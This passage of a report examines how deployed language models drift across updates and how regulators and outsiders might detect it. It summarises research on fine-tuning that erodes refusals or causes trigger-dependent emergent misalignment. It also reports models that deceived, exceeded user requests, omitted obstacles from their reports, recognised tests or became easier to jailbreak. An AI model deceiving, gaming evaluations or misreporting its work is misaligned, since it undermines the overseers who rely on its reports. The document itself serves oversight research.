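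In this case, it was wrong to assume that people use the model the evaluators tested. A duty to report material changes would not have helped at first, because Anthropic did not know there was a change to report.

User complaints are an unreliable substitute for such a duty. Anthropic deliberately changed Claude Code in spring 2026, but three of the changes reached different groups of users on different schedules. The resulting complaints lasted six weeks and described very different symptoms, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026).

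### What a small round of fine-tuning can do

Experiments can separate the effect of training from other changes to a product. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two safety-trained models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and the seven-billion-weight version of Llama 2, an open model. They then gave each model 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers.

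Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, was enough to make it comply with most harmful requests. The results from harmless data matter more for routine updates. After one pass through Alpaca, a widely used collection of harmless instructions and answers, the share of responses given the most harmful grade rose from about 5% to nearly a third for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from below 1% to about 16% for Llama 2. The damage depended on the training settings, and mixing safety examples into the data reduced it but did not eliminate it.

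These models are now old, and the experiment measured only a loss of refusals. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found that narrow training could change a model's behaviour on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code in which the assistant introduced security flaws without telling the user, then asked questions unrelated to programming. On a set of these questions that they selected, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, for example recommending that AI enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

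In a control experiment, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class. The model did not become broadly misaligned, which suggested that the code alone was not responsible. In another version, the researchers trained the model to write insecure code only when a particular phrase appeared. It then gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so an evaluator who didn't know the phrase could have missed them.

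In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues reproduced the effect with other kinds of bad advice and in a model with only half a billion weights. A small update can also reverse the effect. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI restored a misaligned model's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred harmless examples.

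None of this training would come near a compute threshold. Betley and colleagues also tested an open model with 32 billion weights. If each of the 6,000 examples had 500 tokens, the formula 6 × P × D puts the training compute at 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^6), or about 5.8 × 10^17 FLOP. That is less than 1/50,000 of the lower of the EU's two fallback thresholds for companies that modify someone else's model.

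The experiments show that a small update can cause damage, but not how often ordinary updates do. Betley and colleagues used data that was bad in a particular way, and Qi and colleagues' main runs on ordinary data included no safety examples. A frontier developer would normally include safety training in an update and test the result before release. Results from a model with half a billion weights are weaker evidence still, since a larger model may respond differently to the same data. These studies also mainly compare a model before and after one round of fine-tuning, so they don't show whether the damage from several rounds adds up, levels off or reverses.

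### ChatGPT's scores over five versions

OpenAI's August 2026 system card gives some evidence about successive updates to a real product. The table shows the percentage of responses that did not break OpenAI's rules. OpenAI built the tests from cases that earlier models had handled badly, so the failure rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

| Test | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5, May update | GPT-5.5, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
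|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, long conversations | 81.6 | 83.9 | 85.2 | 96.7 | 90.1 |
| Emotional reliance, long conversations | 98.7 | 96.5 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Extremism | 94.3 | 92.5 | 94.3 | 94.3 | 90.6 |
| Gore | 81.2 | 60.4 | 79.7 | 82.7 | 76.5 |
| Sexual content | 88.8 | 83.6 | 98.9 | 97.0 | 91.4 |

The scores do not decline steadily. The gore score fell by more than 20 points in one step and recovered in the next. All five scores fell in the last step, from the June update to GPT-5.6 Sol, but that was a change to a different model rather than another round of training on the same one, so it can't show what repeated fine-tuning does.

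The choice of baseline affects how serious the August result looks. In the long conversations about self-harm, the share of unsafe responses tripled from 3.3% in June to 9.9% in August, but this was still just over half of GPT-5.3 Instant's 18.4%. OpenAI compared the August model mainly with the June version it replaced, and called the fall in the self-harm safety score statistically significant. It found no significant difference on extremism, although the August score was the lowest of the five. If a test can't distinguish a fall of nearly four points from chance, it could also miss a series of smaller falls.

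OpenAI released the August model anyway. Its online experiments had shown no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm, and it promised to monitor the model and investigate the disagreement. After the sycophancy episode, it had committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements even when A/B tests looked good. The August decision didn't clearly break that promise, because OpenAI had not promised to block every model that did worse on a test. But OpenAI again gave more weight to favourable results from live users than to a warning from another source.

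OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with newer ones, because its policies, graders and test data change. To compare a new version with a fixed baseline, a developer therefore has to keep the old version and run it through the current tests.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests can stop a model's release. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what users asked without checking back for instructions.

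Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra had a commercial cost. OpenAI was releasing models quickly, and observers expected GPT-6.1 to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, according to Gangwar (2026) in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. At the time of the GPT-4o update in spring 2025, OpenAI used its tests for deception mostly to track progress, but by September 2026 deception was one reason it cancelled a launch.

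GPT-6.1 was a distinct version with a planned release date, so OpenAI could test it as a whole and keep the previous model in service. Developers can also pause or delay a training run. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks. It held back certain larger reinforcement learning runs for longer and restarted one on 28 August under new safety requirements.

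If OpenAI had instead turned GPT-6 Astra into GPT-6.1 through thirty small updates to the deployed model, it would have had no single launch to cancel. It could still have tested every update against a fixed limit on deception, much as Cursor tested each Composer checkpoint. But if an update had failed, OpenAI might have had to withdraw a model that people were already using, not just postpone a new one.

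OpenAI also made the decision itself. Barez welcomed it but told the Science Media Centre that such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He cautioned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem may not fix the underlying cause.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. OpenAI also found that the new models were easier to jailbreak, or trick into giving harmful help, and it adjusted which high-risk requests they refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, considers the similar alignment scores a bad sign because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. The scores alone can't establish whether he is right,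 but GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested.

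## How small approved changes add up

A developer can test every update to a model and still end up with a much worse one through creep, a gradual decline over a series of changes that each pass their own test. The idea comes from drug trials, where a company can sometimes win approval by showing that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each trial compares the new drug with the most recently approved one, the last drug in the series may be far worse than the first.

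In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) worked out how creep affects diagnostic software whose makers want to keep improving it after approval.

### Comparing with the current version or the original

Feng and colleagues judge a program by its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it correctly identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A useful update may gain on one measure and lose a little on the other. A regulator can allow for this with a non-inferiority margin, ε, which is the largest loss it will accept on any measure. If m(f) is version f's score on a measure, an update from f to f′ is acceptable when

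m(f′) ≥ m(f) − ε on every measure, and m(f′) > m(f) on at least one.

The result depends on which version serves as f. The rule that Feng and colleagues call Reset uses the current version, while Baseline uses the original.

Suppose ε is 0.05, and each update loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other. The losses alternate between the two measures, starting with sensitivity. The table shows the true scores relative to the original, assuming the developer builds each update on the previous one.

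| Update | Change in sensitivity | Change in specificity | Reset | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.025 | +0.0125 | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −0.0125 | Pass | Fail, because neither measure is better |
| 7 | −0.0625 | −0.025 | Pass | Fail, and sensitivity is now outside the margin |
| 20 | −0.125 | −0.125 | Pass | Fail, with both measures outside the margin |

Every pair of updates lowers both measures by 0.0125, so after 20 updates each has fallen by 0.125, two and a half times the margin. All 20 updates pass under Reset. Baseline blocks the second update because the updated model is no better than the original on either measure. If the regulator applied only the margin, without requiring an improvement, Baseline would not block an update until the seventh.

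### Where each rule failed in simulations

Real regulators have to estimate the true scores from a limited number of patients, so Feng and colleagues simulated the rules with sampled data. An update passed only if the data showed, at the 5% significance level, that it was acceptable.

In one simulation, the developer proposed updates like those in the table at 200 points in time. Sampling error made Reset stricter than it would be if it used true values, and Reset approved only about nine updates on average. Performance still crept down, with sensitivity falling from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9%. Under Baseline, both measures finished at about 78%.

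Baseline did badly when the proposed versions first improved and then alternately got worse and better. After the first 15 steps, the newest versions were much better than the original, so a later version could lose much of that gain and still pass. Baseline approved an average of 42 updates, and both measures ended at about 75%, compared with 80% under Reset. Over the whole run, Baseline performed about as well as approving everything.

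A fixed baseline prevents a product from becoming much worse than it was at the start, but it doesn't protect later improvements. Language models often improve quickly, so a rule that compared a 2026 model only with its 2024 predecessor would allow the 2026 model to get much worse.

### Comparing with every approved version

Feng and colleagues' solution is to compare each new version with all the versions already approved, including the original and the best so far. They call a approval bad if the new version is unacceptable compared with any one of them. Their policy, aACP-BAC, limits the expected number of bad approvals over a chosen period. (The name stands for automatic algorithmic change protocol and bad approval count.) It works as follows:

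1. The regulator sets an error budget. In the simulations this was 0.2 expected bad approvals in a window of 15 time steps, or about one in every five such windows.
2. When the developer proposes a version, the policy assigns it part of the budget as its significance level. If the developer proposes a version at every step and the policy divides the budget evenly, each gets a little over 1%, compared with 5% under Reset.
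3. The developer collects new data and compares the proposed version with the approved ones, from oldest to newest. It stops at the first comparison the new version fails.
4. If another version wins approval in the meantime, the developer adds it to the list of comparisons.
5. The new version wins approval only if it passes every comparison before a deadline. In most of the simulations the deadline was five steps or fewer.
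6. Once those tests fall outside the window, their share of the budget becomes available again.

Each comparison in step 3 can use the version's full significance level, even though there are several. A version is wrongly approved only if it passes the first comparison it should fail, and the chance of that is at most the significance level.

aACP-BAC made no bad approvals in either simulation described above. In the simulation where quality rose and fell, it finished at 80%, the same as Reset. But it was slower to approve good updates. When a developer retrained a model on a growing dataset, specificity averaged 85.8% over the run under aACP-BAC and 92.8% under a policy of approving everything, although both finished above 95%.

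The budget also can't protect a product forever. If the window never closed, the policy would eventually use up almost all of the budget and approve hardly any updates. Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts do a full review every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

### How many prompts a small fall requires

The same sampling problem affects a developer that tests whether its model still refuses harmful requests. Suppose an update lowers the refusal rate from 98% to 97.5%. If the developer tests each version on a separate set of n prompts, it needs roughly

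n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. For a fall of half a point, n is about 10,900. For a fall from 98% to 93%, which ten such updates would cause, it is only about 210. Comparing with a fixed baseline therefore makes creep much easier to detect, because the difference grows while the noise stays about the same.

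Running the same prompts on both versions can reduce the number of prompts needed. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) show in *When LLMs get significantly worse* that the noise then depends on how often the result changes between versions. Their formula for the number of prompts is n ≈ 6.18 × (share of results that change) / (size of the fall)². If the refusal result changes in either direction on 1% of prompts, detecting a half-point fall takes about 2,500 prompts. They recommend removing prompts that both versions are almost certain to handle the same way, because these use compute but add little information. They cut one large benchmark nearly in half this way and kept most of the questions whose results changed.

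Who has the burden of proof matters as much as the number of prompts. Cursor released a checkpoint if its tests found no significant regression. With 1,000 prompts per version, a test at the 5% level would miss a half-point fall in the refusal rate about four times in five, so a small test favours the developer. Feng and colleagues instead reject an update unless the data show it is acceptable. With the same 1,000 prompts, a developer that had to prove its refusal rate had fallen by less than one point would fail about half the time, even if the model had not changed.

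Frequent updates also make testing harder. A developer that releases a checkpoint every five hours produces 1,752 a year. If it tests each one at the 5% level, it will get about 88 false alarms a year even if nothing changes. Testing at the 0.1% level would reduce that to fewer than two, but detecting a half-point fall would then take about 27,000 prompts per version, or nearly 48 million a year for the new checkpoints alone.

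### Adding up small deviations with CUSUM

Testing each checkpoint separately wastes information, because ten slightly bad results in a row are stronger evidence than any one of them. Factories have long dealt with this by keeping a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, of small deviations. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a university lecture course, gives the formula for detecting a rise:

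Cₙ = max(0, Cₙ₋₁ + xₙ − μ₀ − k)

Here xₙ is the latest result, μ₀ is the normal level and k is a small allowance. The sum starts at zero and never goes below it, so a run of good results can't offset a later decline. An alarm sounds when the sum exceeds a limit, h. Setting k to half the size of a particular shift detects that shift as quickly as possible for a given rate of false alarms.

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 harmful requests on each checkpoint. If the refusal rate is 98%, the developer expects the model to comply with 20 of them. To detect a fall to 97.5%, which would mean complying with 25, the developer sets k at 2.5, so it subtracts 22.5 from each checkpoint's count, and sets h at 25.

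| Checkpoint | Harmful requests the model complied with | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 |
| 2 | 23 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 21 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 24 | 5 |
| 6 | 28 | 10.5 |
| 7 | 25 | 13 |
| 8 | 27 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 26 | 21 |
| 10 | 29 | 27.5 (alarm) |

Testing each checkpoint separately at the 0.1% level would have required a count of about 34 to flag one, so all ten would have passed. The running sum was last at zero at checkpoint 3, so the trouble probably began around then.

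With these settings, a developer releasing 1,752 checkpoints a year would get roughly one false alarm a year or fewer. Detecting a real half-point fall would take ten or eleven checkpoints on average. Testing those checkpoints would use about as many prompts in total as the single large test needed for one version, spread over two days of releases.

CUSUM prevents creep only if μ₀, the normal level, stays fixed. If the developer recalculates it after every update, the sum compares each version only with recent ones, and a slow decline goes undetected, as it does under Reset. But a fixed level can cause alarms when a model has legitimately learned something. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) reports the same trade-off in simulations of interacting AI agents and conjectures that no monitor can avoid it.

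The false-alarm rate also holds only if the results are independent. Successive checkpoints share most of their training, so if one does badly on a set of prompts, the next may too. In Bourazas's example, moderate correlation between results reduced the average time between false alarms from 200 observations to 38. A statistician can correct for this by modelling the correlation first, but that requires a long record of normal behaviour.

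*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for using these methods to monitor refusals, errors and other behaviour in deployed language models. An alarm could lead a developer to order a human review or suspend a feature. There is little evidence yet on how well this works across model updates. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) covers a related problem, drift within long conversations. CUSUM rules developed on GPT-4o-mini caught only 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A developer may therefore have to recalibrate its alarm for each model, and perhaps after each large update.

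### Drift bounds

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests requiring deployed models to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested. The developer would have to evaluate the model again once D(M₀, Mₜ), the distance between the evaluated model M₀ and the current model Mₜ, exceeds a limit B.

A cautious developer would allow for sampling error as well. Suppose the limit is a three-point fall in refusals, and tests with 1,000 prompts per version show a fall from 98% to 96%. The margin of error (one-sided, at the 5% level) is about 1.25 points, so the true fall could be as much as 3.25 points and the developer should re-evaluate. With 5,000 prompts per version, the same result would have a margin of about 0.6 points and the model could stay in service.

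A developer could instead add up the changes from each update. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, give a formula for this. The developer first declares which questions an update is supposed to affect. After training, it runs the old and new versions on the same questions and counts the answers that changed outside the declared area, which Usama and Qadir call leakage. If ℓₜ is the share of all questions on which update t leaks, then after T updates

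share of answers changed outside every declared area ≤ ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T.

The formula holds because an answer can't differ between the first version and the last unless at least one update changed it. But if each update changes 5% of answers, the sum reaches 100% after 20 updates and the bound becomes useless.

Usama and Qadir also tracked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, over four updates covering medicine, law, a rule for classifying news, and a set of edited facts. By the end, 19% of Qwen's answers and 41% of Llama's had changed outside the declared areas. The researchers then repeated the updates with anchoring, a training method that penalises the model for changing its answers to a sample of ordinary questions. This cut the totals to 4.3% for Qwen and 5.8% for Llama.

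For the anchored models, adding up the four updates gave guaranteed limits of 12.0% and 17.6%. Comparing the last version directly with the first gave limits of 5.2% and 6.8%. These limits were tighter partly because the direct comparison did not add up the uncertainty of four separate tests.

A developer can also measure drift before any answers change. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. If g is the gap in probability between the original model's two most likely answers, an update can change the answer only if the KL divergence is at least g²/2. If the original model gives one option 60% and the next 20%, the gap is 0.4, so the divergence must reach 0.08 before the answer can change. Across 256 trained models, Usama and Qadir found that average KL divergence on questions outside the declared area tracked leakage with a rank correlation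 of 0.94.

A drift bound is a trigger with the same five parts as any other. Unlike the triggers in most current rules, it applies its threshold to accumulated change, so splitting a large change into small steps doesn't avoid it. But it can still allow creep if each successful re-evaluation sets a new baseline. With a three-point limit, ten re-evaluations could permit a total fall of 30 points. This would be the Reset rule with a wider margin. A regulator would therefore also need an absolute minimum or a comparison with earlier approved versions, as in aACP-BAC.

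### Checking internal mechanisms

Interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal calculations produce its answers, might offer a more direct check than testing the model with prompts. The Oxford Martin group proposes identifying the mechanisms that make a model refuse harmful requests and confirming after each update that they are still there. If researchers had traced refusal to 50 internal features, for example, a developer could check those 50 automatically instead of trying thousands of prompts.

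Such checks might also give an earlier warning. A mechanism could weaken over many updates while the model still passed its tests. A developer that saw this happening could intervene before the refusal rate fell.

Current methods describe a model at one moment, and the Initiative says that researchers have no mature way to follow a mechanism as training changes the weights around it. A feature might move to another part of the network and work as before, or it might stay in place while the model learns to answer harmful requests by another route. Until researchers can tell these cases apart, an unchanged feature is weak evidence that the model still behaves the same way.

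Another obstacle is that outsiders often can't see the internals of a deployed system, as Xie notes. Xie recommends basing monitoring on observable behaviour and using internal measurements only as an optional addition. A regulator that relied on internal measurements would depend on the developer's own readings.

### From medical software to language models

Feng and colleagues simulated programs that were judged on two measures, with the correct diagnosis known for every patient. Developers test language models on hundreds of measures, and both parts of the rule for an acceptable update work less well with that many. Some measure will nearly always improve, so requiring one improvement rules out few updates. Requiring proof that no measure has declined is too strict. If a harmless update had a 95% chance of passing each of 100 independent tests, it would pass all of them only 0.6% of the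 time.

Combining the measures into an average makes the rule workable but can hide large changes. In Usama and Qadir's experiments, a medical update to Qwen slightly raised its accuracy on other subjects but changed about 10% of its answers there. Even with anchoring, another update changed 5.3% of Qwen's answers outside the declared area, including about 90% of those to questions closely related to the facts it edited. A developer should therefore set separate limits for the few behaviours that matter most, such as refusing to help with weapons, and accept a looser limit on the rest.

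Many of a language model's answers also have no single correct form. Usama and Qadir found that, on open-ended chat prompts, changing only the batch size (the number of requests processed together) changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's answers and 11% of Llama's, so no update could meet even a 10% limit on changed answers under those conditions. Refusals were steadier. On 720 unsafe prompts, re-running the same model changed 0.3% to 1% of its decisions, and the medical update changed 1.4% to 2.1%. A drift bound is therefore more practical for refusals than for general conversation.

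Developers often use another language model to grade open-ended answers, and that model can change too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) examined five version changes in essay-grading models, and all five significantly altered how severely the models graded. A developer that updates its grader partway through a series could mistake a change in the grader for a change in its own model. It should therefore keep the grader fixed or have the new one regrade the old answers.

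Reusing test prompts causes a subtler problem. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes how a developer can gradually learn the features of a test set from the results, and so produce updates that fit the test without improving the model. Usama and Qadir show how quickly the statistical guarantee weakens when earlier results decide which version goes forward. With four candidates at each step, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible histories after ten updates, and a reused test has to account for all of them. Fresh prompts avoid this, but writing good ones takes expert time.

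Reusing test questions is safe in some cases. When a company picks the highest scorer of several models, that model probably owes part of its score to luck. Chen and Li (2026) prove in *When the Winner's Curse Protects* that testing its successor on the same questions does not raise the risk of approving a false improvement, because the successor must beat a score inflated by luck. This holds only if the company decides how to train the successor without using the test results, so it would not apply to a developer that studies each failure and trains the next version to fix it.

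If a model learns to recognise tests, as CodeBot might, it could refuse less often in ordinary use while still refusing as often in tests. Neither CUSUM nor a drift bound based on those tests would detect the change. Developers can reduce this risk by running the old and new versions on a sample of real requests and comparing the answers, as Usama and Qadir propose for their audits. Harmful requests are rare in ordinary traffic, so developers would need a very large sample or a way to pick them out.

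Real requests also change over time. Suppose a model refuses 99% of openly harmful requests and 90% of disguised ones. If the disguised share rises from 10% to 40%, the overall refusal rate falls from 98.1% to 95.4% even though the model hasn't changed. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that methods like aACP-BAC are guaranteed to control errors only if the data come from the same distribution throughout. In Feng and colleagues' own simulation of changing conditions, where the better version at one time could be the worse one later, sensitivity under aACP-BAC ended at 63%, compared with 77% if the developer had never updated the program.

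Changes in who uses the model are another reason to keep the original version and rerun it instead of relying on its old scores. If the developer runs the original and current versions on this month's requests, a change in users affects both, so any remaining difference is much more likely to come from the updates.

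## Proving which model is being served

A developer can keep an old version of a model and compare it with the current one. Outsiders who want to make the same comparison have to trust the provider to tell them which version they are querying.

### What providers disclose

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published a scorecard rating how well companies disclose changes to models in service. It covers nine providers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven hosts, such as AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which serve models from several developers.

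One rater scored each provider on 29 questions, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary access to its API, the interface that other programs use to call a model. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores but did not score the providers independently, so another rater might have decided some close cases differently. Scores ranged from 8 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI, out of 37. They measure what a company discloses, so a low score is not evidence of misconduct.

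| What the provider offers | Providers out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 |
| Safety test results in figures | 7 |
| A documented name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 |
| A changelog that describes changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety evaluation tied to a fixed snapshot | 1, in part |
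| A way for outsiders to confirm that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

Most providers test their models and publish the results, but they rarely specify exactly which version they tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives scores for gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Programmers request snapshots by names such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores.

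Anthropic comes closest. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, which has a fixed name. But some dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal snapshots, including some without safeguards. This is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those figures don't describe the model customers use.

Even an exact name would not prove what is running behind it, because the name comes from the provider's own server.

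### One name, ten releases

DeepSeek has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024. Its release notes list ten releases under that name over nineteen months, about one every two months. A customer who read the notes could have known about each change.

The same model name can also refer to different systems at different companies. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to OpenAI's models by default, while OpenAI's own API does not. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed 4-bit format, but Groq serves the same weights without disclosing their precision. An evaluation of a model at one company may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour at another.

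Chatbots are even harder to trace. Seven of the nine providers run one alongside their API, and none of the seven discloses which snapshot its chatbot uses at a given time.

### Restrictions on outside testing

Independent researchers could fill some of these gaps by testing the models, but the terms of service of six of the nine providers could restrict this. Cohere's terms forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses about competing products, which could also cover benchmarking.

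Providers do enforce such clauses. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under one in July 2025, and benchmarking was among its concerns, according to press reports. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case doesn't show that Anthropic would treat a university the same way, but a cautious researcher might still not want to risk losing access.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing by academics, auditors and others working in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a fixed period.

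### Three proposed triggers

They also propose replacing vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own duty:

- **Capability:** a provider must fully re-evaluate a model if a change shifts its benchmark scores beyond a set limit, significantly alters its refusals on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous capability.
- **Drift:** a provider must update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts move beyond a set limit while its name stays the same.
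- **Component:** a provider must log and disclose any change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or amount of computation per answer, within a fixed period.

The component trigger applies to changes of any size, so it would have covered the instruction that shortened Claude Code's answers. It would also produce a long log, but a regulator can search a log without sending every entry to users. The trigger's list of components leaves out the weights, so a small update from a process like Cursor's five-hour loop would be covered only if it set off one of the other triggers.

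The proposal does not specify a baseline for those triggers, so a provider that always compared with the previous version could still let small changes add up. Providers might also train their models to stay stable on the fixed tests while changing in other ways. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting approved outsiders use secret ones, but they accept that this would only reduce the problem.

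### Detecting a change with one token

Outsiders can sometimes detect a change to the model without the provider's help. Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every token it could produce, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Retraining or compressing a model usually alters all its weights, so these logarithms tend to change even when the answer stays the same.

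The numbers also vary between identical requests, partly because servers process requests in batches and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. A tester therefore can't just check whether two responses match. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, compare averages instead. Their method sends the letter "x" repeatedly, asks for one token in reply each time, and calculates

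S = (1/n) × Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|

where aᵢ is the average log probability of token i in the first batch of responses, bᵢ is its average in the second, and n is the number of different tokens that appear in either.

Suppose the API returns three tokens. Their averages are −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 in the first batch and −0.52, −1.10 and −3.30 in the second. The gaps are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.30, so S is 0.14.

To judge whether 0.14 is large, the tester runs a permutation test, which mixes the two batches, splits them at random into two new groups and recalculates S. If the model hasn't changed, the real split should give a value of S typical of the random splits. If only 4 of 1,000 random splits give 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.004 and the tester has good reason to think something changed.

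Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models, which they made by fine-tuning, removing weights or adding random noise. The table compares the method with asking 100 algebra questions and with comparing longer text responses. AUC is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The costs are for hourly sampling at the price of GPT-4.1.

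| Method | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparing text responses | 0.670 | $146 |

The method's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, so its lower cost is the clearer advantage. The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It did worse with LoRA, a technique that trains only a small set of added weights. In one model, a single LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

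### Thirty-seven suspected changes

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as served by one company) hourly for over four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven of the ten companies. All but three of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect to know exactly what they are getting.

They found no suspected changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the sample's average rate, they would have expected about six in the time they watched them, so the result is some evidence that OpenAI kept those endpoints stable. One suspected change did affect an OpenAI model, GPT-4o, but that endpoint was on Azure.

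The researchers asked four companies about earlier cases, and none confirmed the changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details. Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

### When the provider withholds probabilities

Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned log probabilities. Their later method, B3IT, needs just the text of the answer.

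B3IT uses inputs for which a model's two most likely first tokens are almost tied. At the lowest temperature setting, the model chooses its most likely token, so an ordinary input always produces the same first token. When two tokens are almost tied, tiny variations in the arithmetic can change which one the model chooses, so repeating the input can produce either. A slight change to the model usually breaks the tie, after which only one of the two tokens appears.

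The tester first sends many short inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. An input with two equally likely answers has a three in four chance of being kept. The tester then sends five of these inputs 50 times each to record a reference, and later sends each of them three more times. If the model hasn't changed and each input's two answers are equally likely, the chance that each of the five inputs gives the same answer all three times is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%.

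Chauvin and colleagues report that B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 in laboratory tests for about $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year to reach 0.88. When the researchers searched 131 commercial endpoints, they found suitable inputs on more than three-quarters.

They also monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's changelog explains one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company began sending requests for a Mistral model with 7 billion weights to a newer one with 14 billion.

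### What outside monitoring can miss

An alarm shows that something changed but not whether the change matters. One of the 37 suspected changes was probably a superficial fix to the tokenizer, the software that converts text into tokens, because the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. A change that made a model much more willing to help with cyberattacks could set off the same alarm. Chauvin and colleagues see their methods as a cheap first check that auditors can use to decide when to investigate further.

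Some important changes may also leave the response to the test input unchanged. A provider could loosen a classifier that blocks dangerous requests without altering the model's response to the letter "x", or shorten long answers without changing the first token.

The log-probability monitor detects sudden changes better than slow ones, because it compares each 24 hours of samples with the 24 hours before. It reports a change only if S exceeds 1.0 and is also far above its recent average. Suppose every average log probability drifts by 0.05 a day in the same direction. Consecutive days differ by only 0.05, so the monitor never reports a change, although the total shift after 60 days is 3.0. If it compared each day with saved responses from the first day, the shift would reach 1.0 after 20 days.

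B3IT keeps a fixed reference, but once a tie has broken, the same input may be little help in detecting later changes, so the tester would have to find new inputs and take a new reference. A long series of updates would then set off repeated alarms without giving a measure of the total drift.

Providers can make monitoring harder, whether or not they mean to. In September 2025 OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter. At the listed prices, that would raise the cost of hourly tracking from 14 cents a year to about $1.70, which is still cheap. A provider could interfere more seriously by recognising the monitor's requests and sending them to an old version. B3IT also failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the tester could not see the model's first token.

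Without the original weights, outsiders can't verify which model they are using. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) points out that, for a closed model, statistical tests can compare an API only with its own past behavior. If a provider switched models the day before monitoring began, the monitor would treat the replacement as normal.

### Hashes and public logs

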